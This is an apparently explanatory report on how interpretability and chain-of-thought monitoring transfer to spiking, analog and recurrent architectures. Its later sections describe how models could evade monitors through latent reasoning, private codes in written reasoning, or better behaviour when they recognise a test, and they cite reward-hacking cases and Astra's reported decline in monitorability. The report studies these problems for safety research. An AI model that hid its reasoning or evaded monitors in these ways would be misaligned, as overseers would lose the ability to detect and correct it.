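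There is some reason to expect spiking networks to learn features similar to those in ordinary networks. *Uncovering the Representation of Spiking Neural Networks Trained with Surrogate Gradient* (2023) compared a spiking ResNet-20 with an ordinary one by measuring how far they agreed on which images are similar. The two resembled each other about as much as two networks of the same kind trained from different random seeds. This doesn't show that they share individual features, but a researcher could test that by training a crosscoder on both.

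Neuroscientists have already used SAEs on related data. *NLDisco* is a tutorial on finding features in recordings of real neurons, and *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies an SAE to a transformer trained on recordings from mice. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) recommends more exchange of methods between neuroscience and interpretability. Spiking networks would suit this exchange because researchers can record every neuron and repeat any experiment.

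### Patching a spiking network

A researcher who patches a spiking neuron has to keep its output and voltage consistent. If the researcher inserts a spike but leaves the voltage alone, the neuron never resets and may fire again when it shouldn't. Replacing the neuron's spikes at every time step avoids this. To test a single moment, the researcher would have to patch the voltage and let the neuron continue from there.

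*Broadly heterogeneous network topology begets order-based representation by privileged neurons* (2018) removes neurons from a simulation of a biological network by preventing their spikes from affecting other neurons. The removed neurons continue to fire and reset.

The firing threshold makes null results harder to interpret. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1.0 reaches a voltage of 2.0, of which 0.6 comes from the neuron under study. If a patch removes that input, the voltage is 1.4, so the neuron still fires and the patch seems to do nothing. The difference may appear later if the neuron resets by subtracting the threshold, which leaves 1.0 without the patch and 0.4 with it. If the neuron resets to zero, the difference is lost. Researchers should therefore follow the effects of a patch over several steps, and patch groups of neurons as well as single ones.

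Patching every neuron or group takes many runs. In ordinary networks, researchers save time by estimating the effects from gradients. In spiking networks, they would have to use surrogate gradients and check a sample of the estimates against real patches. Some spiking networks turn their inputs into random spikes, so two runs on the same image differ. Using the same random spikes in every run would fix this.

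The groups in *Rare Events, Real Signals* would be a good first test. For each neuron, a researcher could block the spikes of the group members that connect directly to it, then block the same number of equally active neurons outside the group that also connect directly to it. If the group matters causally, blocking its members should reduce the neuron's firing more. The experiment would need little compute, since training the network took about 1.5 hours on one GPU and recording all the spikes took less than ten minutes.

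## Networks on analog hardware

Researchers usually study spiking networks as software, where they can record every value and repeat any run. Both are harder on an analog chip, where the weights are physical quantities. Engineers train most networks for these chips on ordinary digital processors and then copy the weights onto the chip. Researchers can still study the digital original, but they have to check how closely the chip matches it. Other networks are trained on the physical device itself, so they have no exact digital version to study.

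### How a crossbar multiplies

A *crossbar* is a grid of wires with a small device at each crossing, whose conductance stores a weight. If $V_i$ is the voltage on row $i$ and $G_{ij}$ is the conductance of the device where that row crosses column $j$, the current in the column is

$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i .$$

Suppose two rows carry 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and the devices in one column have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens. The column's current is 2 + 3 = 5 microamperes. Since a conductance can't be negative, chips commonly store each weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices. If the partner devices have conductances of 20 and 5 microsiemens, the two weights are −10 and 25 microsiemens. The partners' current is 4.5 microamperes, so the result is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 microamperes.

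A digital-to-analog converter turns each input number into a voltage, and an analog-to-digital converter turns each column's current back into a number. The crossbars are small. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, used a chip with 256-by-256 crossbars, so a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix would fill 256 of them. Softmax, normalisation and other nonlinear steps usually run on a digital processor.

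### Where errors come in

| Source of error | When it changes | Does averaging repeated runs remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Programming noise | Each time the chip stores a weight | No |
| Drift of the conductances | Slowly, over time | No |
| Read noise in the devices | At every multiplication | Yes |
| Noise in the output circuits | At every multiplication | Mostly |
| Rounding in the converters | When the input changes | Mostly not |

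Programming noise arises because the chip can't set a conductance exactly. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) gives a formula that earlier researchers fitted to a 64-core chip. For the larger weights in a column, the standard deviation of the error is

$$\sigma = 0.012\,W_{\max} + 0.245\,|W| - 0.54\,\frac{|W|^2}{W_{\max}} + 0.40\,\frac{|W|^3}{W_{\max}^2},$$

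where $W_{\max}$ is the size of the column's largest weight. For that largest weight, the error is about 12% of its value. Small weights have their own constants, and a weight a tenth as large as the biggest has an error of about 30% of its own value. These errors partly cancel in a sum. If 1,000 equal contributions all push an output in the same direction and each is off by 30%, the total is off by only about 1%. An output that depends on large positive and negative contributions cancelling each other has much less protection.

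Rounding can hide weak features even on a chip with no random noise. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) models a converter that scales each input vector so that its largest entry fills the available range. With 7 bits, the rounding error on each entry can be up to 1/126 of the largest entry. Language models often have outlier activations 100 times the typical size, and the error on a typical activation in the same vector can then reach 80% of its value.

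Li and colleagues reduce the problem by shrinking the large inputs and enlarging the matching weights:

$$W x = (W D)(D^{-1} x),$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of fixed scaling factors. The output is the same, but the activations that enter the crossbar are now $D^{-1}x$. To use a probe direction $w$ from the digital original on these activations, a researcher has to change it to $Dw$. In a simulation with parts of Llama-3-8B on analog arrays, this rescaling and a protected path for the largest inputs raised a question-answering score from 24.5 to 43.6.

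### How far a chip departs from its original

In an early comparison on real hardware, Lammie and colleagues trained an image classifier with added noise, so that it would tolerate an analog chip's errors, and copied it onto the chip. There it classified 84.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, 4.1 percentage points below the digital original. Their statistical model of the chip predicted 84.9%, so they could predict overall accuracy closely without knowing the error in each weight.

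The chip's response to particular inputs was harder to predict. Lammie and colleagues tested adversarial attacks, which worked less often on the chip than on digital versions of the network, partly because the researchers had designed the attacks on their model of the chip. Attacks designed with measurements from the chip worked better, but still less well than attacks on a digital accelerator, and they were specific to that chip.

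Adversarial inputs exploit fine details of a network's weights, so they are an unusually sensitive test. A direction that separates French from English text by a wide margin should survive the move to an analog chip much more easily. The result still matters for safety testing, because a search on the digital original could miss inputs that trigger bad behaviour only on the chip.

Language models on analog hardware can differ much more from their digital originals. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a cluster of 16 analog chips, which performed the matrix multiplications in the attention and MLP layers while digital processors did the rest. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 74.8% to 51.2% for Llama-3-8B, but only from 70.2% to 62.8% for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. A diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills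 it in over many rounds, so it can leave uncertain words until later.

An ordinary language model commits to each token as it writes, so if noise changes one word, every later prediction depends on the wrong word. Feng and colleagues tested whether avoiding this problem explains a diffusion model's robustness to noise by forcing a 45-million-parameter diffusion model to commit to tokens at different times. Later mismatches fell from 83.5% when it committed at round 0 to 26.5% when it committed at round 8. Drawing new weight errors in every round gave no consistent advantage over keeping the same errors throughout, so the model's robustness doesn't come from averaging out noise.

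If a network on an analog chip and the original network each generate their own text, their activations will differ after the first different token, even if the hardware adds little error from then on. Researchers can isolate the hardware's effect by giving both networks the same text, token by token. A safety evaluation would still need to let the chip generate its own text, because that is how people would use it.

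The attention cache, where a transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, is another weak point. *Selective KV Cache Protection* simulates analog caches with noise based on measurements of hundreds of chips. Noise in the entries for the first and most recent tokens did the most damage. Many heads put much of their attention on the first token, so an error in its key can change the attention weights at every later position. Recent tokens matter because they carry the local context.

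Across nine language models, average perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 11.06 to 33.91. In one example, the cosine similarity between the noisy and clean attention maps was 0.52. Keeping the first 8 and latest 120 tokens in digital memory raised that similarity to 0.93 and lowered average perplexity to 11.95. An attention map from the original digital model could therefore describe the chip fairly well with this protection but poorly without it. Induction may be especially vulnerable without protection, since one of its two heads looks back at the previous token. The simulation uses four times as much noise at 100°C as at 25°C.

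### Finding a better digital stand-in

Developers can train a model to tolerate these errors. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) did this at IBM with Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B. Despite analog noise, the adapted models performed about as well as versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The training changes the weights, so feature labels from the original Llama may no longer apply. Researchers should instead study the adapted model, which also runs on low-precision digital hardware.

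Another option is to leave the main weights unchanged and train small add-on matrices called adapters. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024), this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a reasoning test under analog noise from 38.0% to 70.7%, still about 15 percentage points below the digital model. The mixture-of-experts study, *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, avoids retraining by keeping the most sensitive parts digital. These include attention and the output layer, because every token passes through them. Interpretability researchers could also read the digital parts exactly.

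Neither approach tells a researcher what errors a particular chip has. To measure those, Lammie and colleagues recorded the inputs $x_b$ and outputs $y_b$ of each layer and looked for the weights that best explain them:

$$\hat{G} = \arg\min_{G} \sum_b \lVert G x_b - y_b \rVert_2 .$$

The result is a digital replica of one chip, including its programming errors and any drift up to the time of measurement. For a crossbar with 256 inputs, the researcher needs at least 256 measurements with linearly independent inputs. With enough additional measurements, read noise largely averages out.

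Lammie and colleagues used the replica to compute gradients for their attacks. Researchers could use the same gradients for attribution or edge attribution patching. They could also train sparse autoencoders on the replica, or trace circuits in it, and then check the most important findings on the chip.

### Networks trained in the device

Copying a network back from the device is harder if nobody knows the equations that describe the hardware. In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton described learning that uses unknown quirks of one piece of hardware. The learned parameters then work only on that hardware, so the computation is "mortal" and, in Hinton's words, "dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). Ordinary weights are "immortal" because they work equally well on another copy of the machine.

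Kleiner points out that "mortal computation" has two possible meanings. It could be an ordinary computation with some details the programmer doesn't know, or something no ordinary computer program can capture. Interpretability researchers can be more hopeful in the first case, because they could try to measure the missing details.

Some training methods leave behind a useful digital model of the device. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024) compares methods by whether they need such a model. Backpropagation through a simulation and physics-aware training both do. Physics-aware training, the method in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021), runs the real device forwards and uses a digital model to estimate gradients. A model can be good enough for training without describing the device closely, so researchers would have to test it before relying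 on it.

Local learning rules and equilibrium propagation don't need a digital model. Equilibrium propagation compares the state a device settles into by itself with its state after a small push towards the right answer. Methods without a backward pass can also work with fewer converters, which *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) presents as an advantage for analog hardware. However, researchers then have fewer places to read activations.

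*Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes learning the design of the hardware itself, using whatever transformations its physics provides. Such a device might have nothing that corresponds to a transformer's layers or residual stream, so researchers would have to find out which physical quantities carry information before they could use most interpretability tools.

The closest existing work to interpretability for such devices seems to be a study of simulated resistor networks. Guzman, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Microscopic imprints of learned solutions in adaptive resistor networks*, trained networks of 300 nodes joined by adjustable resistors. In one task, the voltages at two output nodes, $T_1$ and $T_2$, had to depend on those at two input nodes, $S_1$ and $S_2$:

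$$V_{T_1} = 0.15\,V_{S_1} + 0.3\,V_{S_2}, \qquad V_{T_2} = 0.2\,V_{S_1} + 0.1\,V_{S_2}.$$

*Susceptibility* is meant to identify the resistors that matter most without knowledge of the task. A resistor's susceptibility is the sum, over all nodes, of the squared voltage drop across it when one unit of current enters at that node. Researchers could measure this on a real device. Resistors with high susceptibility tended to be the ones where a small change would most disrupt the trained task.

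These resistors conducted poorly compared with their neighbours, so they steered the current. Some formed walls between regions of different voltage, and others lined corridors that led current to a particular place. In the example, a wall separates $T_2$ from $S_2$ but not from $S_1$, which makes sense because $T_2$ should depend only half as strongly on $S_2$.

But the measure may miss other solutions. Guzman and colleagues note that a network could work through pipelines of highly conductive resistors, although they did not find any. The current through a resistor can't exceed the injected current, so the voltage drop across a very good conductor is always small. Pipelines would therefore tend to have low susceptibility even if the network relied on them. The networks are linear, with only one stable state for each input, so they are much simpler than a network that could process language.

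### Using the tools on a chip

No one seems to have published results from running probes, sparse autoencoders or activation patching directly on an analog or neuromorphic chip. The same is probably true of photonic chips, which compute with light. The rest of this section is inferred from how the hardware works.

Reading activations is fairly easy on a chip like Lammie and colleagues', because the inputs and outputs of each layer already pass through converters, where a researcher can record them. Feng and colleagues' system also moves weights away from defective columns, so a researcher would need its map to know which column belongs to which neuron. If several layers run without leaving the analog domain, each new reading point needs another converter. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) warns that frequent conversion can cancel much of the efficiency gain, so manufacturers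 have a reason to leave such converters out.

A probe can learn directly from noisy readings because training combines many examples. Sparse autoencoders are harder to train on them, because random noise spreads over every direction and a few atoms can't reconstruct it. An autoencoder that fitted the noise would learn atoms for it. Averaging several readings of each input would help, as would training on a replica of the chip.

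Patching requires a way to write an activation back. While the activation is in digital form, the researcher can change it before it enters the next converter. But a converter with a fixed range cuts off values above its limit. If the limit is 6, a steering vector that raises an activation from 3 to 8 has the same effect as one that raises it to 6. If the converter instead scales to the largest entry, one large edit makes the rounding coarser for all the other entries. A useful control would be a random steering vector with the same largest entry.

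Patching a stored key in an analog attention cache means reprogramming the devices, which adds new programming noise. Researchers should therefore compare the patch with a run in which the chip rewrites the original key, because part of the measured effect could come from the rewriting.

Noise also makes patching slow. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue that noise makes it harder to identify the exact states behind a system's behaviour. This is true of a single run, but repeated runs can recover an average effect. Suppose the score of interest has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs. Each measurement of the effect compares a normal run with a patched one, and the noise in both contributes to the error. With $n$ independent pairs, the standard error is

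$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}{n}} .$$

Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes 1,250 pairs of runs, whereas a deterministic digital model needs one pair. Testing all 1,225 connections in the Mamba model from the name-completion study would take about 1.5 million pairs. The researcher could save time by first testing every connection to a standard error of 0.1, which takes 50 pairs each, and then retesting only the promising ones more precisely.

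Alternating normal and patched runs also helps if some of the noise changes slowly, because both runs in a pair then share that noise. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two scores, 250 pairs would be enough. In a simulation, the researcher could remove even more noise by using the same random numbers for both runs, but this isn't possible on a physical chip.

To find out whether a result holds on other chips, a researcher has to test more chips rather than repeat runs on one, because each chip has its own programming errors. If the true effect varies between chips with a standard deviation of 0.1, estimating its average to a standard error of 0.02 takes at least 25 chips, however many times the researcher runs each one.

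## The risk that safety methods stay tied to one architecture

Few people depend on spiking or analog networks today, so it does little harm that most interpretability tools are untested on them. It would matter much more if widely used models changed design and the tools didn't keep up. The argument for worrying about this has four steps:

1. Researchers build safety tools for the architecture that most models use.
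2. Companies adopt a new architecture when it is cheaper or performs better, whether or not the tools work on it.
3. Adapting and checking the tools takes time.
4. In the meantime, people use the new models with weaker inspection than the old ones had.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues say that the aims of interpretability research are largely independent of architecture, but that its methods "focus almost entirely on transformers". The large hybrids of 2026 are attractive mainly because they save computing resources.

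The other two steps depend on how long the delay lasts and how much inspection is lost. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso began their 2024 study by asking "How well will current interpretability techniques generalize to future models?", and used Mamba as a test case. Barez and colleagues report that at least a few techniques have transferred, with varying success. They list as open questions how recurrent states store information, whether those states use superposition, and how to trace causes from one state update to the next.

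### How long the tools took

The table shows when early studies of each kind appeared, going by the first preprint:

| Tool | Architecture or model released | Early study | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention maps | Mamba, December 2023 | March 2024 | 3 months |
| Fact editing | Mamba, December 2023 | April 2024 | 4 months |
| Steering vectors, tuned lens and probes | Mamba, December 2023 | April 2024 | 4 months |
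| Circuit discovery | Mamba, December 2023 | July 2024 | 7 months |
| Sparse autoencoders, compared with a transformer's | Mamba, December 2023 | October 2024 | 10 months |
| Sparse autoencoder on the recurrent state | Qwen3.5, February 2026 | May 2026 | 3 months |
| Circuit tracing on a large hybrid | Qwen3.5, February 2026 | Apparently none | 10 months so far |

These delays are short by the standards of academic research, but the three-month figure for Qwen3.5 depends on the starting date. The delay was 17 months counting from the December 2024 preprint that introduced the model's Gated DeltaNet layer, or 8 months counting from September 2025, when Alibaba used the layer in an earlier model, Qwen3-Next.

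The delay also mattered less for Mamba than for Qwen3.5. Hardly anyone relied on a Mamba model in early 2024, while researchers were adapting their tools, but Alibaba released Qwen3.5 for general use straight away.

A first study also doesn't show that a tool is ready for the models people use. WriteSAE's atoms worked better than deletion in a model with 0.8 billion parameters but not in one with 4 billion, and Qwen3.8 has 600 times as many parameters as the larger model. Architecture is only part of the difficulty, since size is a problem for transformers too. Barez and colleagues note that training the transcoders for circuit tracing can take thousands of GPU-hours on a 9-billion-parameter model, and they consider the largest models out of reach.

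### Reasons to expect a small gap

Future architectures may be fairly similar to transformers. The hybrids keep a residual stream, which is why probes and steering vectors needed few changes to work on Mamba. The features in that stream also seem to be largely the same as in transformers. Researchers therefore don't have to start over when a company replaces three quarters of a model's attention layers.

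Automation could shorten the delay further, because adapting a known tool to a new layer is mostly a programming task and AI agents are increasingly good at programming. However, the same agents can help companies design new architectures. Automation narrows the gap only if it speeds up adapting tools more than it speeds up changing architectures, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

Many safety tests don't depend on architecture. A tester who tries to jailbreak a model, or counts how often it deceives a simulated customer, can run the same test on a transformer, a hybrid or an LSTM. But behavioural tests can miss a backdoor, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. People most want to examine a model's internals in these two cases.

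How much safety is lost in moving to a new architecture also depends on what the tools would have caught in a transformer. Barez and colleagues say that many studies assume mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. If current tools would have caught little, going without them for a year would reduce safety only slightly.

### Tools that run but mislead

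The timeline shows when each tool first ran on a new architecture, which is easier to establish than when it first gave correct results. A probe returns a score for any vector, and a sparse autoencoder finds active atoms in almost anything. Barez and colleagues call such problems silent failures, since a steering vector that stops working produces no error message. Mamba often stores a word one token late, so patching the recurrence at the word itself can give a clean result that leads to the wrong conclusion.

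A false "all clear" is the most dangerous result of this kind. Suppose a company builds a simplified stand-in for a hybrid model, searches it, and finds no circuit for deception. Barez and colleagues point out that this is a finding about the stand-in, which may compute the same outputs differently from the hybrid model. They suggest testing the stand-in with interchange interventions, in which a researcher changes a feature in the stand-in, makes the corresponding change in the real model, and checks that both outputs change in the same way. This test requires only that the model's activations can be patched, so it should work for recurrent layers too.

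They also recommend that researchers state exactly how much of a model they searched. For a hybrid, that should include which layers they searched and whether they searched the recurrent states.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring, a safety method outside interpretability, depends even more directly on architecture. Modern reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. Models have been surprisingly explicit in this text, sometimes writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

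*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why monitoring a model's chain of thought works on transformers. A conclusion that forms in layer 50 can't reach layer 10 at a later token unless the model writes it down and reads it back as input. Long chains of dependent steps therefore have to pass through the text.

Suppose a 60-layer model can do one dependent step per layer, and a problem needs 300 such steps. The model needs at least five passes through its layers, so it has to write down an intermediate result at least four times. Korbak and colleagues call this the *necessity* to think out loud. Models also have a *propensity* to write out reasoning they could have done silently. Propensity is less reliable, because training could change it, or a model could learn that someone is reading.

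A monitor may miss misbehaviour even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning. The incriminating part could be elsewhere, and the model could in principle use words in a private code. Korbak and colleagues expect models to keep using ordinary language by default because they learn from so much of it.

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations wrote the paper, which lists new architectures among the main threats to this method. A later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, describes a move away from transformers as "probably most worrying" among the threats it covers.

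### Which kinds of recurrence hide reasoning

Switching from transformers to state-space models would not by itself remove the need to write out intermediate reasoning. A state-space layer passes its recurrent state only to the same layer at the next token, so a conclusion reached in layer 50 still can't get to layer 10 unless the model writes it out. Mozer and colleagues report that state-space models with ordinary linear updates are no more expressive than transformers.

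The delta rule complicates this. Suppose a layer has stored the number $s$ under a key of length one. If a new token has the same key and a value of zero, the stored number becomes

$$s + \beta(0 - s) = (1-\beta)s .$$

Suppose the input is a string of bits, with $\beta = 2$ for a 1 and $\beta = 0$ for a 0. If the stored number starts at 1, it changes sign at every 1, so it is negative when the number of 1s so far is odd. One layer can do this for a string of any length. A transformer can solve the same problem by combining bits in pairs and then combining the pairs, but this takes ten layers for 1,024 bits. Standard versions of the delta rule keep $\beta$ below 1, so the stored number can't change sign this way. However, Mozer and colleagues say that mixing Gated DeltaNet with ordinary transformer layers gives a more powerful model than either alone, so the large hybrids may need to write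 down somewhat less than a transformer would.

A *looped transformer* runs the same layers several times for each token. If the 60-layer model goes through all its layers twice, it can do 120 steps before writing, and the 300-step problem takes two written notes instead of four. Less of the reasoning is visible, but the amount of silent reasoning is still limited.

*Latent reasoning* can remove the limit. The model feeds its last hidden vector back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes this as

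$$h_t = F\big(E(x),\, e_{1:t}\big)_{\text{last}}, \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t),$$

where $E(x)$ is the prompt as vectors, $F$ is the transformer, $h_t$ is its hidden vector at the last position, and $g$ either adjusts that vector or leaves it alone. The vectors $e$ take the place of written steps. With enough of them, the model could solve the 300-step problem without writing a word until the answer. A network that sent information from deep layers back to shallow ones at every token could do the same.

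There are performance reasons to build such models. Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that writing is a wasteful way to keep track of simple facts. A person might talk through a calculus problem, but it would be odd to keep repeating aloud how two characters in a novel are related. They want models to do more of this tracking through "implicit activation dynamics". On this view, the change that worries Korbak and colleagues would make models more capable.

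Because full recurrence is slow to train, Mozer and colleagues suggest training an ordinary transformer first and adding recurrence later. If that works, a company could fairly quickly turn an existing model into one that reasons silently, and safety researchers might get little warning.

### Monitoring a model that doesn't write

If a model stops writing out its reasoning, a monitor can still use the model's activations. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested how well this works on versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One version wrote out its reasoning, and another answered directly. Two others, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in latent vectors. CODI learns from its own written reasoning, and SIM-CoT also trains a decoder to turn each latent vector back into the matching written step.

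Latent reasoning improved accuracy by most of the amount that written reasoning did. The model solved 25.5% of school maths problems without reasoning, 55.5% with the latent method CODI, 56.1% with the latent method SIM-CoT, and 61.9% with written reasoning.

In some prompts the user suggested an answer, which was always correct, and the monitors had to detect whether the model had relied on this hint. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. The monitors saw only the run with the hint. If the hints had been wrong, a monitor could have succeeded just by checking whether the answer matched the hint, since the models rarely made the same mistake by themselves. Ferreira and colleagues also trained the models further so that all of them used the hints often.

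A probe on the activations at the answer was the most consistent monitor across tasks and types of reasoning. Monitors that read written reasoning could match it on maths, where a hint often produced an answer that didn't follow from the steps. They did worse on common-sense questions, where many arguments can support the same answer. Turning the latent vectors into text and training a monitor on the result closed the gap on maths but not on common-sense questions. The task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the model wrote its reasoning down.

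This is encouraging, but the conditions favoured the probe. The models were small and researchers had deliberately trained them to show the behaviour, and the probe was trained on many correctly labelled examples. Nobody has a comparable set of labelled examples of a large model plotting against its developers. A probe also finds only what someone trained it to find, whereas a person reading a chain of thought may notice a problem nobody had thought of.

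### The dispute over Astra

The issue became public in September 2026, when The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique made OpenAI's Astra model perform better but reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the technique is reportedly "recurrent depth", another name for a looped transformer. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

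Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. If the reply is accurate, Astra is like the looped model with two written notes instead of four, and still has to write out long reasoning. But depth limits only the number of sequential steps, and a newer model may do more useful work in each step than GPT-4 did.

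Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from the system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the model. It is much less clear that the architecture caused this. Pachocki said monitorability was getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", in a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*

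OpenAI adds in its safety overview that most of the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes from tests that told it to do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This roughly fits Korbak and colleagues' distinction, because when a model can do a task silently, only its propensity to reason out loud keeps the reasoning visible, and it can override that propensity.

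Settling the question would require running the same monitorability tests on two models trained on the same data, one with loops and one without. Outsiders can't do this for Astra. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, proposes that companies regularly report externally verified information about how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning. It suggests using *opaque serial depth*, roughly the longest chain of steps that a model can carry out without passing through readable text. This would be 60 for the ordinary model in the example and 120 for the looped one. The number is an upper limit, so it doesn't measure how much hidden reasoning a model actually does.

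### What safety assessments rely on now

The contents pages of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give some idea of how much companies depend on each method. The section on monitorability starts on page 43 and runs for about 28 pages. Other sections before page 71 cover jailbreaks, deception, and outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but no heading up to that point mentions interpretability. The text may still use some interpretability, but the headings suggest it is not a main source of evidence.

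When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed the model's internal representations related to being tested and checked whether it then behaved worse. Even so, Korbak and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, wrote that interpretability needs further breakthroughs before people can rely on it to oversee AI agents.

At present, a new architecture would probably weaken safety assessments more by making written reasoning less informative than by breaking sparse autoencoders. But if written reasoning does become less informative, companies will need to use tools that read activations, such as sparse autoencoders, on models with unusual kinds of recurrence, where those tools have been tested least.

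Some safety arguments already assume that architectures won't change much. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that for such a case to rest on reading a model's reasoning, the most advanced AIs "have to keep looking like LLMs" with readable chains of thought, or another model must translate their reasoning into text. Developers would also have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing anything down. Relying on this method therefore gives developers a reason not to adopt new architectures.

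### Measuring and reporting what is lost

The easiest remedies aim to make any loss of monitorability visible. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider monitorability before they adopt a new architecture, and explain the decision in the system card if they go ahead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also calls for standard measures and for developers to use them in deployment decisions in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It warns that technical and commercial pressures could make chain-of-thought monitoring impossible.

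*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers two such measures: *legibility* (whether a reader can follow the text) and *coverage* (whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Any capable language model can score both from a prompt, so the method costs little to run. A fall in coverage after a change of architecture would be a useful warning. But a company can still ignore reports and scores if it has decided that the better performance justifies the loss.

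### Tools and benchmarks for more than one architecture

Another approach is to define tools by what they need, such as activations that can be read and edited, instead of by the names of a transformer's parts. It also helps to separate findings that should carry over from those that can't. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault and colleagues use three levels of explanation from the neuroscientist David Marr. Applied to induction, they look like this:

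| Level | Question | Induction |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What task does the system solve? | Continue a sequence that appeared earlier |
| Algorithmic | What procedure does it use? | Attach each token to the one before it, then look up the match |
| Implementation | What carries out the procedure? | Two attention heads in a transformer; a convolution and a recurrent state in Mamba |

The first two rows hold for both Mamba and transformers, and only the last differs. A tool that looks for attention heads works at the level of the last row, so it will fail on Mamba. A test that swaps one of the repeated words and checks where the model's behaviour changes works at a higher level, so it carries over more easily from one architecture to the other.

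Mineault and colleagues list eight proposals. The most relevant here is to use neuroscience methods for interpretability and bring the results back to neuroscience. Neuroscientists study brains without complete knowledge of their wiring, so their methods assume less about a system's design. This makes the methods easier to move between architectures, but they also ignore information that AI researchers have, such as the exact weights. Another proposal is to scale up models of human thinking based on probability theory. Most of the rest involve copying useful properties of brains or simulating brains, which would add new architectures to inspect. Mineault and colleagues describe many of the proposals as early-stage.

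Benchmarks could show whether a tool works on several architectures. Barez and colleagues suggest using small models with known mechanisms and tasks with known circuits, although they doubt that researchers agree on what a good explanation is. To test safety tools, researchers could plant the same backdoor in a transformer, a Mamba model and a hybrid, then give each model to other researchers who don't know the trigger. If a tool finds the backdoor in the transformer but not in the Mamba model, it hasn't transferred, even if it runs well on both. The models should be as similar as possible in size and training data, because differences in either could also cause a failure.

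### Architectures designed to be readable

Developers could design models that are easier to interpret instead of adapting tools to each new design. Barez and colleagues call this interpretability by design. One of their examples is the weight-sparse transformer, in which most weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others. Another is the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which replaces fixed nonlinear functions with learned functions of one variable that a researcher can plot. These ideas may help with transformers, but someone would have to work out the equivalent of a weight-sparse transformer for Gated DeltaNet.

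Cost is the main obstacle to adopting more interpretable architectures. Companies change architectures to save money or improve performance, so an interpretable design that is slower or weaker will struggle to compete. Barez and colleagues expect deployed systems to keep their conventional dense designs in the medium term, so researchers will still need tools that work on models after training.

Making a model easier to interpret doesn't always make it perform much worse. Pitorro and Treviso removed a nonlinear function from a small Mamba-2 to make it easier to analyse, and its translation quality barely changed. In Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, SIM-CoT, which adds training to make latent vectors decodable, scored slightly higher than CODI on maths (56.1% against 55.5%) and slightly lower on common-sense questions (64.4% against 66.4%). Both experiments used models with about a billion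 parameters or fewer. If larger models also lose this little performance, a developer could add a decoder when first training a model to reason in latent vectors, instead of leaving others to build one afterwards.
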